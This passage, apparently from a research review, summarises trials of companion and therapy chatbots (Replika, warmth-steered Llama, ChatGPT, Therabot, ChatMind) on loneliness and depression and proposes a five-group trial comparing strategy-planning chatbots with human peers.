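In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community.

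Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on the social health scale did not show this benefit. A study that only asks users whether a chatbot helped could therefore be misleading, because people may sincerely believe it improved their social life when a broader questionnaire shows no change.

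### Warmer chatbots over four weeks

A developer might respond to these results by making the chatbot warmer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,028 adults chosen to represent the UK population. Each person talked to a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

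The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth by changing its internal activations:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activations, and v is a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards seeking a relationship with the user. A model pushed this way uses more humour, expresses simulated emotions, talks about itself and may claim experiences of its own. The setting λ ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). At 0, the model behaved as usual.

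Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk about either personal matters or UK policy, and gave only some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations.

Users initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. The extra improvement in mood also faded. Users of the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in future AI companionship. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect on both, and extreme warmth put people off.

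About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. They estimate one more for every 11 who discuss personal matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one.

After four weeks, the warm group showed no clear benefit over the cold group. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combines loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough that a difference much greater than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

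Memory also made no difference to emotional or social health, even though people noticed which chatbots remembered them. This weakens the argument that a supportive chatbot mainly needs memory to stay as useful over time.

Comparing warm chatbots with cold ones cannot reveal a benefit that all chatbots share. Kirk and colleagues therefore followed another 1,506 people who had only one conversation. People who discussed personal matters with a chatbot for a month ended up with no better emotional health than those who had talked to one once. People who discussed politics for a month did slightly better. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month or a single conversation. The study had no human conversation partners.

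### The OpenAI and MIT study

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

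Participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent less time socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps rule out that lonely people just used it more. But participants chose how long to chat, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

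Shi and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, report that 2,539 people enrolled, so the 981 in the results are only 39% of them. The researchers excluded people who missed daily tasks, rarely used the chatbot or did not complete the surveys. If people who found the chatbot unhelpful were more likely to stop, the results make a month of use look better than it is.

Shi and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the 28 days, whether they wanted to talk about personal issues with AI, a human, both or neither.

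| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in AI and less inclined to choose a person, though most still chose a person as well. These are stated preferences, and the researchers did not record whether anyone called a friend less often.

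Repeated use can quickly change how people feel about AI. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. It encouraged 89 of them to use chatbots for social and emotional conversations, and their attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points. Greater attachment does not mean that the conversations helped them, as the results from Kirk and colleagues show.

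### Therapy chatbots and symptoms

Chatbots that follow a course of therapy have stronger evidence, mostly for depression. *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports results for Therabot, which Dartmouth researchers built with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. After eight weeks, its users, who all had a diagnosed mental health disorder, had on average 51% fewer symptoms of depression and 31% fewer symptoms of anxiety than at the start. Some would probably have improved without Therabot.

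*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Depression consistently fell in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. In one trial, depression scores improved by about 0.44 standard deviations more among students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks than among those who received only information.

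Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a plan adds anything to an ordinary chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, they randomly assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app that guides each session from the person's problem to a small next step. Another had unstructured conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The third used neither.

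On a standard depression questionnaire, the ChatMind group improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than the group with no chatbot, and the ChatGPT group by 0.44. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. Neither produced a significant improvement in anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression.

The trial comparing ChatMind with ChatGPT gives no support to the idea that structure improves on generic conversation, but it was too small to rule it out. Only 44 people used ChatMind and 60 used ChatGPT, and the planned sample was large enough to detect only a very large effect. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, so many people received only part of the structured programme. ChatMind's plan also covers a whole session, whereas an ESC strategy planner chooses a strategy before every reply.

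### Why the results differ

Differences in the comparison groups explain part of the disagreement. In one of the 2024 experiments, people who sat alone for 15 minutes became lonelier, so almost any activity would seem beneficial by comparison. The UBC and Replika trials compared chatbots with a daily journal or a word game, which is a stricter test because those activities also give people a routine and contact with researchers. Only the UBC trial compared weeks of chatbot use with weeks of contact with another person.

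The 2024 results and the UBC results may not contradict each other, because the result also depends on when loneliness is measured. Suppose a student's loneliness score is 37 every evening, falls to 31 after a chat and returns to 37 by the next evening. Measuring it just after each chat would show a benefit every day for two weeks, but asking the student on day 15 how lonely they have been would probably show none.

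Loneliness and depression may also respond to different kinds of help. A program can teach someone to question gloomy thoughts, and they may feel less depressed without meeting anyone. Loneliness depends more on a person's relationships, which a chatbot may not change. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, likewise treats the evidence that therapy chatbots reduce symptoms as stronger than the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness.

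Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots are further limited because those people chose to use them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people who used it that way reported lower wellbeing. Using it for companionship may have lowered their wellbeing, or people with lower wellbeing may have been more likely to seek companionship there.

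A longer study from the UBC laboratory, described by 404 Media, followed more than 2,000 people for a year and gives some support to both explanations. Higher chatbot use predicted slightly more loneliness later, and more loneliness predicted slightly higher chatbot use. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

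Random assignment solves this problem, but it gives companions to people who would never have wanted one, and Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments suggest that people who choose AI benefit most from it. Randomized trials can also miss the people with the most to gain. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, in which the half who received an AI care robot improved more than the others in loneliness, isolation and depression. Changes with another robot were not significant. It is still unclear whether isolated people would gain more from a weekly visitor than from a robot.

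### A trial that would test strategy control

None of these trials compares a strategy-controlled system with human peers over several weeks. Only the UBC trial directly tested whether generic empathy falls short of peer contact, and it was short and involved students who were only mildly lonely. The claim that strategy control also falls short is an inference from related evidence. Sam resembled an ESC system in its warmth and purpose but did not plan its strategies, while ChatMind followed a plan but was not compared with a human peer.

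A trial that could settle the question would recruit people who share a current problem, such as a recent cut in working hours, and randomly assign them to one of five groups for 12 weeks.

| Group | What the participant receives | What the group helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chatbot with a strategy planner and a memory | The method itself |
| 2 | The same chatbot and memory, without the planner | Whether planning strategies adds anything |
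| 3 | A person who lost hours in the past and only listens and helps | Whether a human with shared experience does better than group 1 |
| 4 | Another participant with the same problem, with each helping the other | Whether giving help matters as well as receiving it |
| 5 | A one-sentence daily journal | Whether any of the others beats a simple routine |

Groups 3 and 4 differ in more than one way, because a helper who has overcome the problem may know things that a fellow participant does not. The researchers would need a sixth group, with helpers who had never faced the problem, to separate the effect of shared experience from that of human contact.

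All contact should be by text, so that the human groups don't benefit from a friendly voice or an earlier meeting. Participants should know whether they are talking to a person or a machine, as they would in ordinary life. The researchers should ask everyone beforehand which they would prefer, but not use the answers to assign them to groups. They could then check whether a chatbot helps only the people who wanted one.

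The main measurements should be taken at 12 weeks and six months, at least a day after the last conversation. They should cover distress, loneliness and whether people had dealt with the problem. In the woman's case, that means asking whether she has fixed hours and is up to date with the rent. The researchers should also measure the human helpers' wellbeing, since supporting someone for 12 weeks can be tiring, and try to survey everyone who started, including those who dropped out.

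A trial like this would have to be large, because choosing strategies seems to have only a small effect. For a comparison of two groups with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups (d = 0.2) takes about 390 people per group. If a quarter drop out, each group needs to start with about 520, or 2,600 across the five groups. The group whose members help each other needs more, because two people in the same conversation tend to have similar outcomes. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.2, that group needs 20% more people.

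To show that a chatbot is as good as a peer, researchers must decide in advance how large a gap they would accept, perhaps 0.2 standard deviations, and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough, as Kuta's small trial illustrates.

These trials would also need clinicians on call. Therabot's developers warn in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) that generative AI without clinical oversight can be dangerous for people in a crisis, and volunteer peers should not have to handle an emergency alone either.

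If the chatbot with a planner matched both human groups at six months, the claim that strategy control does not carry over to peer support would be wrong, at least for this kind of problem. If it beat the chatbot without a planner but did worse than the human groups, strategies would be useful but not enough to match human peers. If people who helped each other without an experienced helper did better than people who only received help, that would be good evidence that part of the benefit of peer support comes from giving it.
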